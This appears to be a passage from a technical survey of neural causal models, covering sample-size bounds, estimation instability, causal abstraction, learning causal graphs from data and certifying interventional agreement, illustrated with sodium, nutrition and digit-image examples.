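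During training, the method pairs a batch of noise points with a batch of data points so that the total distance between them is small. If the batch mixes people whose parent variables have different values, the pairing makes the noise depend on those variables, which amounts to hidden confounding. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues therefore pair noise with data only within groups of people whose parent variables have the same values.

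In the unconfounded ellipse test, the method's error was 0.76%, compared with 2.3% for a flow without the transport pairing. Most of the improvement on 607% therefore didn't depend on the pairing, although the pairing helped a great deal when the flow ran in only two steps (1.06% with it, 33.6% without). The simulation multiplies each axis length by a positive number that depends on the angle, which preserves order in each coordinate by construction. The test doesn't show how the method performs when order isn't preserved.

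De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also used a hospital database, MIMIC-CXR, to generate chest X-rays showing how a patient's image would look if their sex, race, age or disease were different. They used classifiers to check whether the new images matched the requested characteristics. After random changes, the accuracy score for race differed from its value on real images by 0.73 points, compared with 12.54 for an earlier method. The earlier method was closer for age, at 0.30 years against 0.51. They stress that such scores are not evidence of causal validity. The example with 2 + 2U and 2 − 2U shows why, since both models would pass these tests. Both produce the right distribution of treated outcomes and return a person to the starting point when we undo the change.

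### Reasons to believe that ranks stay the same

The best reason to assume rank preservation is knowledge of the mechanism, as with network capacity and download speed. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues compare rank preservation with an assumption from epidemiology, that exposure to a risk factor never lowers anyone's risk, and say that whether it is appropriate depends on the context. The two assumptions differ, because under 2 + 2U the treatment preserves ranks but lowers the outcome of the 2% of people with U below −2.

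Rank preservation is doubtful when more than one hidden factor matters, as in the model with W. If one factor determines how ill patients are and another how well they respond to a drug, two patients who are equally ill without the drug can differ greatly in how ill they are with it.

An ordinary randomized trial can sometimes refute rank preservation. If rank preservation holds, a group defined before treatment should have the same distribution of ranks in both arms, so a group that ranks high untreated and low treated would be evidence against it. But even if every group's distributions match, people may have changed places within the groups, and the trial can't show whether they did. A crossover trial, which gives each person both treatments at different times, comes closer to showing this, but the researcher still has to assume that the person's noise was the same both times.

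## How much data does it take, and what goes wrong in practice?

If the causal graph is right and an effect is identifiable, every graph-constrained NCM that fits the observational distribution exactly gives the correct value for that effect. But a researcher has only a sample from that distribution, and training usually stops before the fit is perfect.

Earlier we treated the 256 people in the sodium survey as the whole population, and the front-door formula gave a rate of high blood pressure of 0.469 under do(D=1). If they are instead a random sample from a much larger population, this estimate has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 0.040. With sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.55.

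Most of this uncertainty comes from the 28 low-vegetable eaters with low sodium. To predict what would happen if the low-vegetable eaters switched diet, we applied the rate of high blood pressure among these 28, 15/28, to 84 people. That rate has a standard error of 0.094, so the predicted number of cases is uncertain by about 8 people, or 0.031 of the 256. This accounts for about 59% of the estimate's variance (the square of its standard error). An NCM trained on the survey has the same 28 people to learn from, so it could do better only by assuming something more about blood pressure. For a standard error of 0.01, the survey would need about 4,150 people.

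### Estimating effects from 1,000 to 1,000,000 rows

Xia and colleagues tested how well NCMs estimate effects on the four identifiable graphs from their identification experiment: back-door, front-door, M and napkin. They ran 25 trials for each graph at each of 15 sample sizes, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 rows, for a total of 1,500 trials. Each trial used a new random SCM over binary variables. In the graphs where P(Y | do(X)) can differ from P(Y | X), they adjusted the SCM until the average treatment effect was at least 0.05 away from the difference in the data, so that a method that ignores confounding would not succeed by luck.

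Because the effects were known to be identifiable, they trained one NCM per trial to fit the data, without also maximizing or minimizing the effect. Training ended when the loss had not improved by at least 10^(−6) in 100 epochs. They then intervened on the fitted network and computed the effect from a million noise draws. The experiment took about 300 hours on GPUs, or 12 minutes per trial.

They compared the NCM with two other methods. One was the plain generative model from an earlier section, which has no causal graph and uses P(y | x) as its answer. The other was weighted empirical risk minimisation (WERM), a method from 2020 that estimates the effect without modelling the whole distribution. In a back-door graph, such weighting makes the treated group resemble the whole population. If one in four people of a certain kind get the treatment, each treated person of that kind counts four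 times. WERM uses more complicated weights for the same purpose in other graphs.

They measured fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ_v P(v) log(P(v) / P̂(v))

where P is the true observational distribution and P̂ is the model's. It is zero when the two are equal. The plain model's fit improved with more data but, as described earlier, its estimate of the effect was right in only one graph, M. The NCM's fit improved too, and its error on the effect was comparable to WERM's.

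This is a good result for the NCM, since it models the whole distribution and WERM estimates only the effect. However, the original code for WERM wasn't available, so Xia and colleagues wrote their own version, and WERM's designers might have got better results with the method.

A harder test used 1,000,000 rows and replaced every binary variable except X and Y with a string of 20 binary digits. Each string determines the original value, so the true effect doesn't change, but the networks have to learn which strings mean 0 and which mean 1. Counting how often each string occurs wouldn't solve the problem, because there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible strings, more than the number of rows. The NCM's error was no higher than WERM's. The test is still easier than many real problems with this many dimensions, because only one yes-or-no fact about each string matters.

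### How a good fit can hide a bad answer

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand how errors in fitting the observational distribution affect the causal answers. They also expect that matching the distribution closely enough may be difficult in larger problems.

A small case shows part of the link. Suppose 1,000 people are alike in every recorded way, and half of those who take a treatment recover. If 500 people take it, the estimated recovery rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 0.022. If only 1%, or ten people, take it, the standard error is about 0.16, even though the causal question is still about all 1,000 people.

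Imperfect training adds its own error, and the loss barely registers it. The loss is an average over rows, so ten treated people have 1% of the weight in this group. Suppose a network gives the treated a recovery rate of 0.7 instead of 0.5. This raises the average loss by

0.01 × [0.5 log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.3)] ≈ 0.0009

With 1,000 rows, chance alone can easily produce a difference this small. If half the group took the treatment, an error that raised the loss by the same amount would move the rate only from 0.5 to about 0.53. Two networks can therefore fit equally well even though one is wrong by 20 percentage points and the other by 3.

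Bellot (2026), in *Two Layers of Instability in Causal Estimation*, states a general rule about such errors. It measures the difference between two distributions by their total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. If recorded variables Z account for all the confounding and the outcome is at most K, then a shift of size δ in the data distribution can change the average outcome under do(X=x) by an amount of the order of

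K × δ × (the largest value of 1/P(x | z))

We can check this by supposing that the group of 1,000 belongs to a population of 100,000 and changing the outcome of one of its ten treated people. This is a shift of 1/100,000. The recovery rate among the group's treated people changes by 1/10, and the group is 1/100 of the population, so the result of the back-door formula changes by 1/1,000. That is 100 times the shift, and 100 is 1/P(x | z) for a treatment that 1% take. The size of the group cancels out, so if a treatment is equally rare in a small group and a large one, misjudging one treated person's outcome changes the result by the same amount in either.

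James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov described this kind of instability in 1997. Bellot extends the rule to graphs with hidden confounding in which no chain of dashed arrows links the treatment to a variable that it directly affects. For a front-door graph, where X affects Y only through Z, the factor 1/P(x | z) becomes the largest value of

Σ_x' P(y | x', z) P(x') / (P(y | x, z) P(x))

over y and z. In the sodium survey, for the high-vegetable diet, the largest value comes from people with low sodium and high blood pressure. The top is 96/256, the rate of high blood pressure if everyone had low sodium, and the bottom is (27/108)(144/256) = 36/256. The factor is about 2.7, compared with 1/P(D=1), about 1.8, for an ordinary conditional average. Neither is alarming, because both diets are common.

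Bellot shows that the factor with hidden confounding is at least as large as the factor without it, and that both are at least as large as the factor for a conditional average. A simulation with 35 settings and shifts of 0.025 gave the same order. But the comparison was uneven, because the simulation applied nearly the worst possible shifts to the causal quantities and changed only the share of people treated for the conditional average.

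### Larger graphs and unstable formulas

Errors can grow much more in large graphs. *Stability of Causal Inference* (Schulman and Srivastava, 2016) studies the condition number of the calculation that turns observational probabilities into an effect, which is the factor by which the calculation can magnify small relative errors in its input. The paper gives identifiable effects in graphs with n observed variables whose condition number is of order exp(n^0.49). For these effects, an answer accurate to d bits requires observational probabilities accurate to d bits plus on the order of n^0.49 more. With 100 variables, ignoring the unspecified constant, that is nearly ten extra bits, so the probabilities must be measured several hundred times more accurately.

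According to *Causal Identification in Time Series Models*, the sample size therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to the condition number. The paper also reports that if chains of dashed arrows never link more than c variables, the condition number grows only like c^c, however large the rest of the graph is. The value of c^c is 4 for c = 2 and 256 for c = 4. Later research showed that two formulas for the same effect can magnify errors very differently, even if they agree exactly on perfect data.

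### Jumping between models that fit almost equally well

All of this instability comes from the question itself, so no choice of method removes it. Bellot describes a second kind of instability, which depends on how a researcher computes a single estimate from the data.

Suppose two models are identical except that the second adds A × exp(−k × p(x, z)) to the outcome, where p(x, z) is the density of people with treatment x and characteristics z. Let A = 5 and k = 25. Where the density is 0.4, the extra term is about 0.0002, and where it is 0.002, the term is about 4.8. The two models produce almost the same data because few people have the combinations of x and z for which the models differ much. But the intervention do(X=x) gives treatment x to everyone, including people with characteristics for which it is rare. If 10% of the population have characteristics for which the treatment is this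 rare, the models' average outcomes under do(X=x) differ by about half a unit.

If a researcher reports the answer from the best-fitting model, a tiny change in the data can switch the choice from one model to the other and move the answer by that half unit. Bellot proves that such jumps can occur with continuous variables and flexible models when some treatments are rare enough in part of the population. Common estimators that fit one model of the treatment or the outcome can jump this way, and so can a single trained NCM, because it is also one model chosen for its fit.

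A weighted average of the answers from all plausible models changes only slightly when the data change slightly, because the weights also change only slightly. Training several NCMs from different starting parameters and averaging their answers is a crude version of this, although nothing guarantees that the starting parameters represent the plausible models fairly.

Bellot points out that a bad prior gives a stable but wrong estimate, and that the average and the best-fitting model's answer agree anyway in simple settings with plenty of data.

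### Sample sizes that work for every model in a class

Identifiability means that unlimited data would determine the answer. But even a consistent estimator, one whose error vanishes as the data grow, may need a thousand rows for one SCM and a billion for another. In *PAC-Causal Learnability*, Wei, Jha and Page (2025, revised 2026) ask for a single sample size that is enough for every causal model in a class. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard framework in machine learning theory.

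Their definition starts with a class of models, an error tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. The guarantee holds at sample size n if some method satisfies

P(error of the estimate > ε) ≤ δ

for every model in the class, including the worst one. The question is PAC-causal learnable if, for every ε and δ above zero, some finite n is enough.

An instrument shows how an effect can be identifiable but not learnable. Suppose a researcher uses gifts of free vegetables to study diet, with all variables continuous:

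X = πZ + U_X

Y = βX + U_Y

Here Z is the size of the gift, X is the amount of vegetables eaten, Y is blood pressure, and U_X and U_Y may be correlated. The effect β equals Cov(Z, Y)/Cov(Z, X) whenever π isn't zero. But if the gift hardly changes what people eat, both covariances are close to zero and small compared with the sampling error. A large enough sample works for any fixed nonzero π, but no single sample size works for every nonzero π. The effect is learnable only if the researcher can assume that the instrument's strength is at least some λ > 0.

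Wei and colleagues measure this difficulty with a quantity they call identification strength, S(ε). It is the smallest distance between the data distributions of any two models in the class whose effects differ by more than ε. The distance used is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same data. If S(2ε) is small, every method, including NCMs, needs at least on the order of log(1/δ)/S(2ε) rows. If S(2ε) is zero, no sample size is enough.

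They also prove a general upper bound, in which the sample size grows with two more things. The first is the complexity of the answer, since estimating a whole curve of effects takes more data than estimating one number. The second is the difficulty of estimating the intermediate quantities that the method needs, such as each person's probability of getting the treatment.

They then work out three settings. The bounds below leave out constants:

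| Setting | Order of the number of rows that is enough |
|---|---|
| Comparing each person with themselves at other times | log(1/δ) / (E[W(1−W)] ε²) |
| k instruments with total strength at least λ | k + √(k log(1/δ)) / (λ²ε) + log(1/δ) / (λ²ε²) |
| Effects that vary with recorded characteristics, no hidden confounding | (complexity of the effect + log(1/δ)) / (α(1−α)ε²) |

The first setting is the self-controlled case series, which researchers use to study vaccine safety. It compares how often an event happens in a risk period, such as the week after a vaccination, with how often it happens to the same people at other times, so their fixed characteristics cancel out. W is the fraction of the observation time that falls in the risk period. Over a year of observation, W(1−W) is 0.25 if the risk period is half the year and about 0.019 if it is one week, so a study with the one-week period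 needs about 13 times as many cases.

In the second setting, halving the strength of the instruments quadruples the last term, which no method can avoid. Adding more instruments makes it harder to learn how they affect the treatment, but their number matters much less than their strength because the last term usually dominates when ε is small.

The third setting generalizes the earlier 1,000-person example. Overlap means that people of every recorded kind have some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it, and α is the smallest of these chances. α(1−α) is 0.25 with half the group treated and 0.0099 with 1% treated, so the bound is about 25 times larger with 1% treated. The variance of the difference in recovery rates between treated and untreated people grows by the same factor. With a 50% recovery rate in both arms, it is 0.25/500 + 0.25/500 = 0.001 when half are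 treated and 0.25/10 + 0.25/990 ≈ 0.025 when 1% are. If α can be arbitrarily close to zero, no sample size is large enough for the whole class. In the earlier graph with the hidden factor recorded, α is exactly zero because nobody with the factor eats the high-vegetable diet.

The bound in the third setting also requires good estimates of the treatment probabilities and the average outcomes. If a method plugs these estimates in directly, the general theorem requires their errors to be of the order of αε. Some methods combine the estimates so that only products of their errors affect the answer, and then errors of the order of √(αε) are small enough. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the two limits are about 0.005 and 0.07. Fitting an NCM and intervening on it does not combine the estimates in this way.

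Because the constants are missing, these bounds describe how the required sample grows but not whether a study needs 4,000 rows or 40,000. Wei and colleagues also leave open whether the terms for complicated answers and auxiliary estimates are unavoidable. The bounds are still useful for planning a study, since a researcher with a weak instrument can compare the cost of recruiting four times as many participants with the cost of making the offer twice as persuasive.

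### Grouping variables and values

The networks also become hard to train on images and long records. To address this, Xia's dissertation proposes abstraction, which means building a causal model of a few broad concepts instead of thousands of measurements.

Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, build such models in two steps. The first step groups variables. In their example, a nutrition study records restaurant, dish, carbohydrate, fat, protein and body mass index (BMI), and the researcher drops the restaurant and merges the three nutrients into one variable, calories. The second step groups values. With nutrients in grams, calories are 4 × carbohydrate + 9 × fat + 4 × protein, so 50 grams of carbohydrate and 50 grams of protein both count as 200 calories.

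The groups must not create a loop. In the sodium graph, we couldn't merge diet with blood pressure and keep sodium separate, because sodium would then be both an effect and a cause of the merged variable.

The coarse model can match the detailed one at all three levels only under what Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition. This condition requires values in the same group to have the same effect on every other coarse variable, whatever the values of the unobserved variables. In the nutrition study, swapping 50 grams of carbohydrate for 50 grams of protein must never change anyone's BMI. If protein and carbohydrate affect weight differently, no model that contains only calories can match the detailed one at all three levels.

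If the condition holds, the researcher needs a graph only for the coarse variables. This graph has an arrow from one group to another if any member of the first has an arrow to any member of the second. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a causal question about the detailed variables is identifiable from this graph exactly when the corresponding coarse question is. The max-min search therefore works unchanged on the coarse variables.

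Grouping can still lose information needed for identification. Suppose we merge sodium and blood pressure into one group in the sodium graph and keep only the blood pressure value. The invariance condition holds because nothing in the graph comes after blood pressure. But the coarse graph is the original diet graph, in which the effect is not identifiable.

Xia and Bareinboim simulated the nutrition study to estimate how the choice of dish affects the chance of being overweight. The detailed data contained 32-dimensional codes for restaurants and dishes. The coarse version had three yes-or-no variables: unhealthy dish, high calories, and a BMI of at least 25. The effect is identifiable, so the max-min gap should close. It closed quickly for the NCM trained on the coarse variables but stayed open for NCMs trained on the detailed data, whether raw or rescaled. The coarse NCM's estimates were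 also much more accurate.

### Images

In the nutrition study, the researchers supplied the groups. But nobody can list which images belong together, and without further knowledge, the only grouping certain to satisfy the invariance condition is the one that merges no values.

Xia and Bareinboim therefore train a network to translate each image into a code from which a second network can reconstruct the image. Ideally, different images get different codes, so the condition holds. They then train an NCM on the codes. The codes can put the same information in a form that is easier to learn from, though they don't reduce the number of possible values.

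They tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits in which colour and digit are strongly correlated. Most 0s are red, for example, and 5s tend to be cyan. They asked for three kinds of image that correspond to the three levels:

| Question | Correct images |
|---|---|
| Images in which the digit is 0 | Mostly red 0s |
| Images after an intervention sets the digit to 0 | 0s of every colour |
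| What images of 5s would have looked like as 0s | Mostly cyan 0s |

The NCM trained on codes produced images close to the correct ones for all three questions. An ordinary GAN that accepts labels and an NCM trained directly on the pixels both had trouble separating colour from digit. Readers have to judge these results by eye from sample images, and the dataset has only two labels and a known graph.

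### When a group mixes different things

Researchers can rarely check the invariance condition, and it often fails. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, give the example of total cholesterol. It combines HDL, which lowers the rate of heart disease, and LDL, which raises it, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which one increases.

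Their solution is to treat a coarse intervention as a random choice among the detailed ones. They illustrate it with two insurance companies that sell three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. Insurers approve 90% of claims under plans 1 and 3 but only 10% under plan 2. Plan 1 makes up 80% of the cheap plans that company A sells, and plan 2 makes up 80% of those that company B sells.

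To answer what would happen if everyone had a cheap plan, they give each customer a cheap plan at random, in the proportions in which the customer's company sells them. The approval rate is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at company A and 0.26 at company B. The companies are equally common in the model, so the overall rate is 0.5. (The paper's printed answer is 0.596, because its last line weights the companies 0.7 and 0.3.)

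The company now affects approval even among people with a "cheap" plan, because it indicates which cheap plan they probably have. The coarse graph therefore needs a new arrow from company to approval. In general, if a merged variable X has an arrow from Z and an arrow to Y, the researcher has to add an arrow from Z to Y. If X shares a hidden cause with Z, the researcher has to add dashed arrows from Z to Y and from X to Y instead. Xia and Bareinboim prove that the graph with these additions contains exactly the constraints that still hold.

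Adding arrows to a causal graph can make effects unidentifiable, and this can happen in the sodium example. We recorded sodium only as low or high. Suppose the exact amount matters for blood pressure, and within the "low" group, people who eat more vegetables eat less sodium. The "low" category then combines amounts with different effects, so the coarse graph needs a direct arrow from diet to blood pressure. As in the earlier potassium example, that arrow makes the effect unidentifiable. A larger survey with the same two categories would not change this, but recording sodium in grams might.

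## Can the causal graph itself be learned from data?

Every guarantee so far assumes that the researcher has the right causal graph. Two simple models show why the graph is hard to learn from the same data.

### Two linear models with one joint distribution

Let X be sodium intake and Y blood pressure, both measured in standard deviations from the average. In Model A, sodium affects blood pressure. X is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1, and

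Y = 0.6 X + noise of variance 0.64

Model B is the mirror image. Y is a standard normal variable, and

X = 0.6 Y + noise of variance 0.64

In both models, all the noise is normal, each variable has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.6. The means, variances and covariance determine a joint normal distribution, so the two models produce data with the same distribution. But if we set X to 2, the mean of Y moves to 1.2 in Model A and stays at 0 in Model B.

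Lungu, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *The relative value of interventional and observational samples*, prove that every linear model of two normal variables has a mirror image like this. Suppose the cause has variance s², and the effect is w times the cause plus noise of variance τ². In the mirror image, the former effect is the cause, with variance w²s² + τ², weight ws²/(w²s² + τ²) and noise variance s²τ²/(w²s² + τ²). If s² = 1, w = 0.6 and τ² = 0.64, the mirror image has the same three values. The reversed diet network from an earlier section is a mirror image for two yes-or-no variables.

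### What observational data can narrow down

With three or more variables, the data can rule out some graphs. Suppose for now that diet, sodium and blood pressure have no hidden confounding. If diet affects sodium and sodium affects blood pressure, diet and blood pressure are associated, but the association disappears among people with the same sodium intake. The same is true if both arrows point the other way, or if sodium affects both of the others. But if diet and blood pressure both affect sodium, they are independent in the whole population and become associated among people with the same sodium intake.

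Graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences of this kind. The three graphs in which sodium is a link or a common cause are equivalent to each other but not to the graph in which it is a common effect. The 25 possible graphs without loops on three variables fall into 11 equivalence classes. Six of these graphs have an arrow between every pair of variables, and they are all in one class because they imply no independences.

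Even finding the right class requires assumptions, such as no hidden confounding and faithfulness. Faithfulness means that every independence in the data comes from the graph rather than from coincidence. Suppose a drug raises blood pressure by 3 points directly and lowers it by 3 points through weight loss. The drug and blood pressure are then independent, so a search that relies on independences would leave out the direct arrow between them.

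To choose between graphs in the same class, the researcher has to restrict the mechanisms or the noise. As mentioned earlier, it is enough to assume linear mechanisms with non-normal noise. *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, 2024) lists two alternatives: nonlinear mechanisms with additive noise, and linear mechanisms with normal noise of equal variance for every variable.

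Non-normal noise can reveal the direction of causation. For example, let X be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y be X plus independent noise with the same distribution. Then Y − X is independent of X, so the data fit a linear model with independent noise in which X causes Y. In the other direction, the best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which is exact when Y is 2 or −2 but off by 1 when Y is 0. The error depends on Y, so no such model fits from Y to X. If X and the noise were both normal, the error would be independent of Y, and this test could not reveal the direction.

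### Searching for a graph by gradient descent

The number of possible graphs grows from 25 for three variables to about 4 × 10^18 for ten. Around 2018, researchers began replacing the search through separate graphs with a smooth optimisation that can include a neural network.

Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions*, used the name "neural causal models" before Xia and colleagues did, but for a different object. Their model has one network per variable and a table of beliefs, each of which is the probability that one variable is a direct cause of another. It has no shared noise, so it can't represent hidden confounding. Training repeats three phases:

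1. Draw random graphs according to the current beliefs, hide from each network the variables that are not its parents in the graph, and train the networks on observational data.
2. Let something outside the model change the mechanism of one variable, without revealing which. Guess that it is the variable that the networks now predict worst. Then draw more graphs and score how well each predicts the other variables.
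3. Strengthen the beliefs in arrows that appear in the better-scoring graphs.

If sodium affects blood pressure, an outside change to sodium also shifts blood pressure, and a graph with an arrow from sodium to blood pressure predicts that shift. Ke and colleagues' method uses such shifts to learn the graph. It made no errors on most of the test graphs with up to 13 variables, but it made 7 on a 13-variable graph with all 78 possible arrows and 6 on an 11-variable protein network. It correctly guessed which variable had been changed 95% of the time with three variables and 71% with eight. Ke and colleagues had no proof that the method finds the true graph.

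Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data*, supplied such a theorem for a related method. Their networks also have inputs that training can switch on and off, but loops are ruled out by a constraint that Zheng and colleagues had introduced in 2018. Put the strengths of all possible arrows among d variables in a matrix A. The graph has no loops exactly when

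trace(e^A) − d = 0

The trace adds up the strengths of all routes that lead from a variable back to itself. For two variables with an arrow of strength 0.5 in each direction, the left side is about 0.26, and it is zero only if at least one arrow has strength zero. Because the left side changes smoothly with the strengths, gradient descent can push it to zero.

The method scores a graph by how well it fits all the datasets together, minus a penalty for each arrow. A variable's mechanism must stay the same in every dataset where nobody intervened on that variable. Brouillard and colleagues proved that the best-scoring graph is equivalent to the true one given the interventions, and that it is the true graph if there is a separate experiment on each variable. The theorem assumes unlimited data, no hidden confounding and a version of faithfulness. Gradient descent may also fail to find the best-scoring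 graph. In simulations with 10 and 20 variables, the method had the best results overall, although an older method that assumes linear mechanisms and normal noise often did better when those assumptions held.

### Networks trained on simulated graphs

Both methods run a new optimisation for every dataset. Many current methods instead train one network on thousands of simulated datasets with known graphs, then apply it to a new dataset in a single pass. In *CauScale*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a network of this kind for large graphs.

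CauScale takes as input the data table, with the values set by interventions marked, and a matrix that summarises which variables are associated when the others are held fixed. One part of the network processes the rows and passes its output to another part, which builds a representation of the graph. To save time, the network repeatedly averages pairs of rows after extracting information from them. For each pair of variables, it outputs the probabilities of no arrow, an arrow one way and an arrow the other way.

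Peng and colleagues trained their network on graphs of 10 to 500 variables and tested it on graphs of up to 1,000. It took less than a second per graph, while an earlier method based on the smooth loop constraint took about three hours. The training data came from linear mechanisms and random neural networks, and the tests added sigmoid and polynomial mechanisms that were absent from training.

The main error measure is the structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows to add, remove or reverse to get the true graph. On graphs with 100 variables and 400 arrows, CauScale made about 15 errors for linear mechanisms, 126 for sigmoid ones and 252 for polynomial ones. Those tests included interventions on every variable. Peng and colleagues also tested the same network with observational data only:

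| Mechanisms | In the training data? | Right direction, with interventions | Right direction, observational data only | Errors, observational data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes | 99.9% | 99.0% | 40 |
| Neural network | Yes | 99.5% | 98.8% | 134 |
| Sigmoid | No | 94.6% | 88.9% | 156 |
| Polynomial | No | 81.7% | 72.1% | 259 |

The direction columns show the share of true arrows for which the network gave the right direction a higher probability than the reverse. The 99% score without any interventions is consistent with the two linear models because the simulated data contained clues to direction that real data may lack. Variables without parents had a uniform distribution, not a normal one, and as in the coin-toss example, a non-normal cause can reveal the direction. The noise variances were also all within a factor of two of each other.

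Montagna and colleagues tested this dependence on the training data using an earlier pretrained network and pairs of variables. On linear models with normal noise, the network did no better than chance, whatever they trained it on. A network trained on one type of mechanism was close to chance on another type. Training on several types reduced the error rate from about 50% to about 20% on linear and nonlinear test data.

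Training on a mix of mechanism types can also remove information about causal direction. Montagna and colleagues give a linear model from X to Y and a nonlinear model from Y to X that produce the same joint distribution. A network trained only on the linear model learned to answer "X causes Y", and one trained only on the nonlinear model learned the opposite. A network trained on equal amounts of both was right half the time. The researchers argue that such coincidences are rare among models with additive noise. Similarly, *DAG-FM* (2026) proves that the observational distribution determines the graph with probability 1 if the simulated mechanisms come only from four families and certain other conditions hold, including faithfulness and no hidden confounding.

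CauScale's results are weakest when both the graph size and the mechanisms are new to the model. With 1,000 variables, 2,000 arrows and polynomial mechanisms, it made 3,985 errors with interventions and 2,074 without. A graph with no arrows would have made fewer errors in both cases. CauScale did better than the other methods on simulated gene data with 100 genes and 400 arrows, making 291 errors while they made about 400 or more. Peng and colleagues did not test it on real observational data. *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents* (2025) describes growing concern about how far results on simulated graphs generalise.

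Hidden confounding is a further difficulty. When Peng and colleagues hid the 8 most influential of 100 variables, CauScale's average precision for linear mechanisms stayed above 97%. But CauScale can't output the dashed arrows that mark hidden confounding, so it can't supply the graph that an NCM with shared noise needs. *FoundCause* (2026) tries to detect hidden confounding from observational data, but acknowledges that the task has no unique answer without further assumptions.

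### How many interventions settle the direction

Lungu and colleagues take a Bayesian approach to the two linear models. They start with equal probabilities for three structures (X causes Y, Y causes X, and no arrow) and examine how these probabilities change as data accumulate.

If there is no arrow between two variables, observational data alone eventually show it, and four times as much data roughly halves the remaining probability of an arrow. If there is an arrow, the probability of "no arrow" goes to zero as data accumulate, but the probability of the true direction settles at a constant between 0 and 1. The constant depends on the prior for the weights and variances. A common prior makes it exactly 1/2, and one of the other priors tested made the wrong direction more probable.

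Now let some of the samples come from an experiment that sets X to a fixed value. The probability of the wrong structures then shrinks roughly like e^(−rN), where N is the total number of samples and r depends on the mix. Putting the numbers of Models A and B into their formulas, with X set to 2, gives these rates:

| Share of observational samples | r if X causes Y (Model A) | r if Y causes X (Model B) |
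|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.589 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.327 | 0.093 |
| 70% | 0.207 | 0.107 |
| 90% | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

If X causes Y, experimental samples are best, and each one cuts the remaining doubt by about 45%. If Y causes X, an experiment on X leaves Y unchanged. This result rules out X causing Y, but it would also occur if X and Y were unrelated, so the researcher needs observational samples to show that they are associated. A researcher who doesn't know the direction should therefore take about 70% observational samples in this example. When experiments are expensive and surveys are cheap, it helps to add as many observational samples as possible to a fixed number of experimental ones.

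The size of the intervention can matter more than the mix. If the experiment sets X to only 0.3, the best rate for Model A is 0.027, about 1/22 of the best rate with X set to 2. The formulas describe large samples from two normal variables with no hidden confounding, so they can help with planning but can't be applied directly to larger graphs.

### Certifying agreement without finding the graph

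A researcher may not need the graph if all the remaining candidate models predict the same results for the interventions of interest. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this into a procedure called Interventional Separation Selection (ISS):

1. List all the candidate models that fit the observational data.
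2. Find the cheapest allowed intervention for which two of the candidates predict different results.
3. Carry it out on the real system and discard the candidates that were wrong.
4. Repeat until no allowed intervention below a cost limit separates the remaining candidates.

Suppose X and Y are both 1 in some system, and the candidates are that Y copies X, that X copies Y, and that they are unrelated. Setting X to 0 shows whether Y copies X. If Y stays at 1, two candidates remain, and setting Y to 0 shows which is correct. But if only interventions on X are allowed, the procedure stops after the first experiment. Both remaining candidates are then guaranteed to agree with the real system about every intervention on X, although the procedure hasn't determined whether Y affects X.

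The guarantee holds if the true model is among the candidates. It covers models of binary variables when the researcher already knows each variable's parents and the form of its noise. It also covers continuous variables up to a chosen tolerance, under some conditions on the mechanisms. Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only observational data can give such a guarantee. However much data such a method has, its average error over the allowed interventions is, for at least one candidate, at least half the largest disagreement between any two candidates.

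Their main test examines which features image-classifying networks respond to. Each image shows three handwritten digits. One of them, the pointer, selects the left digit if the pointer is below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The label records whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the observed images, high-valued digits are reddish and low-valued ones greenish, so a network could use either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 images made no errors on new images of the same kind, but their answers differed from those given by the digits' shapes on 26% of images in which the researchers had edited one digit.

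ISS audited 18 networks on 10 images each by recolouring or swapping digits. It needed 13.6 edits per image on average, at a total cost of 4.0, compared with 33.9 for edits chosen at random. The true model was among the candidates in 96% of runs, and all 1,728 of those runs gave a correct certificate.

The exception shows how much the results depend on the list of candidates. Three networks had a hidden bypass, so an internal unit that all the candidates treated as important had no effect. When the audit could also set this unit directly, 97% of the certificates at the higher cost limit were wrong. ISS tests only interventions on which the candidates disagree, and they all agreed about this unit. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of the wrong certificates.

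ISS also requires intervening repeatedly on the same case while its noise stays unchanged. This is easy with a neural network, which can be rerun on edited copies of the same image, but impossible with a patient.

### From a wrong graph to a wrong effect

A single wrong arrow can substantially change the estimated effect. Suppose body weight Z affects sodium X with weight 0.6, and blood pressure is Y = 0.5 X + 0.5 Z + noise, with normal noise throughout and X and Z both of variance 1. The effect of one unit of sodium on blood pressure is 0.5. An arrow joins every pair of variables, so the data fit all six ways of directing the arrows without a cycle equally well. If a researcher reverses the arrow between body weight and sodium, the graph implies that sodium also affects blood pressure through body weight, and the estimate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If blood pressure comes before sodium in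 the graph, the estimate is 0.

*Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) points out that a set of variables to hold fixed may be valid in the estimated graph but invalid in the true one, and researchers may not realise it.

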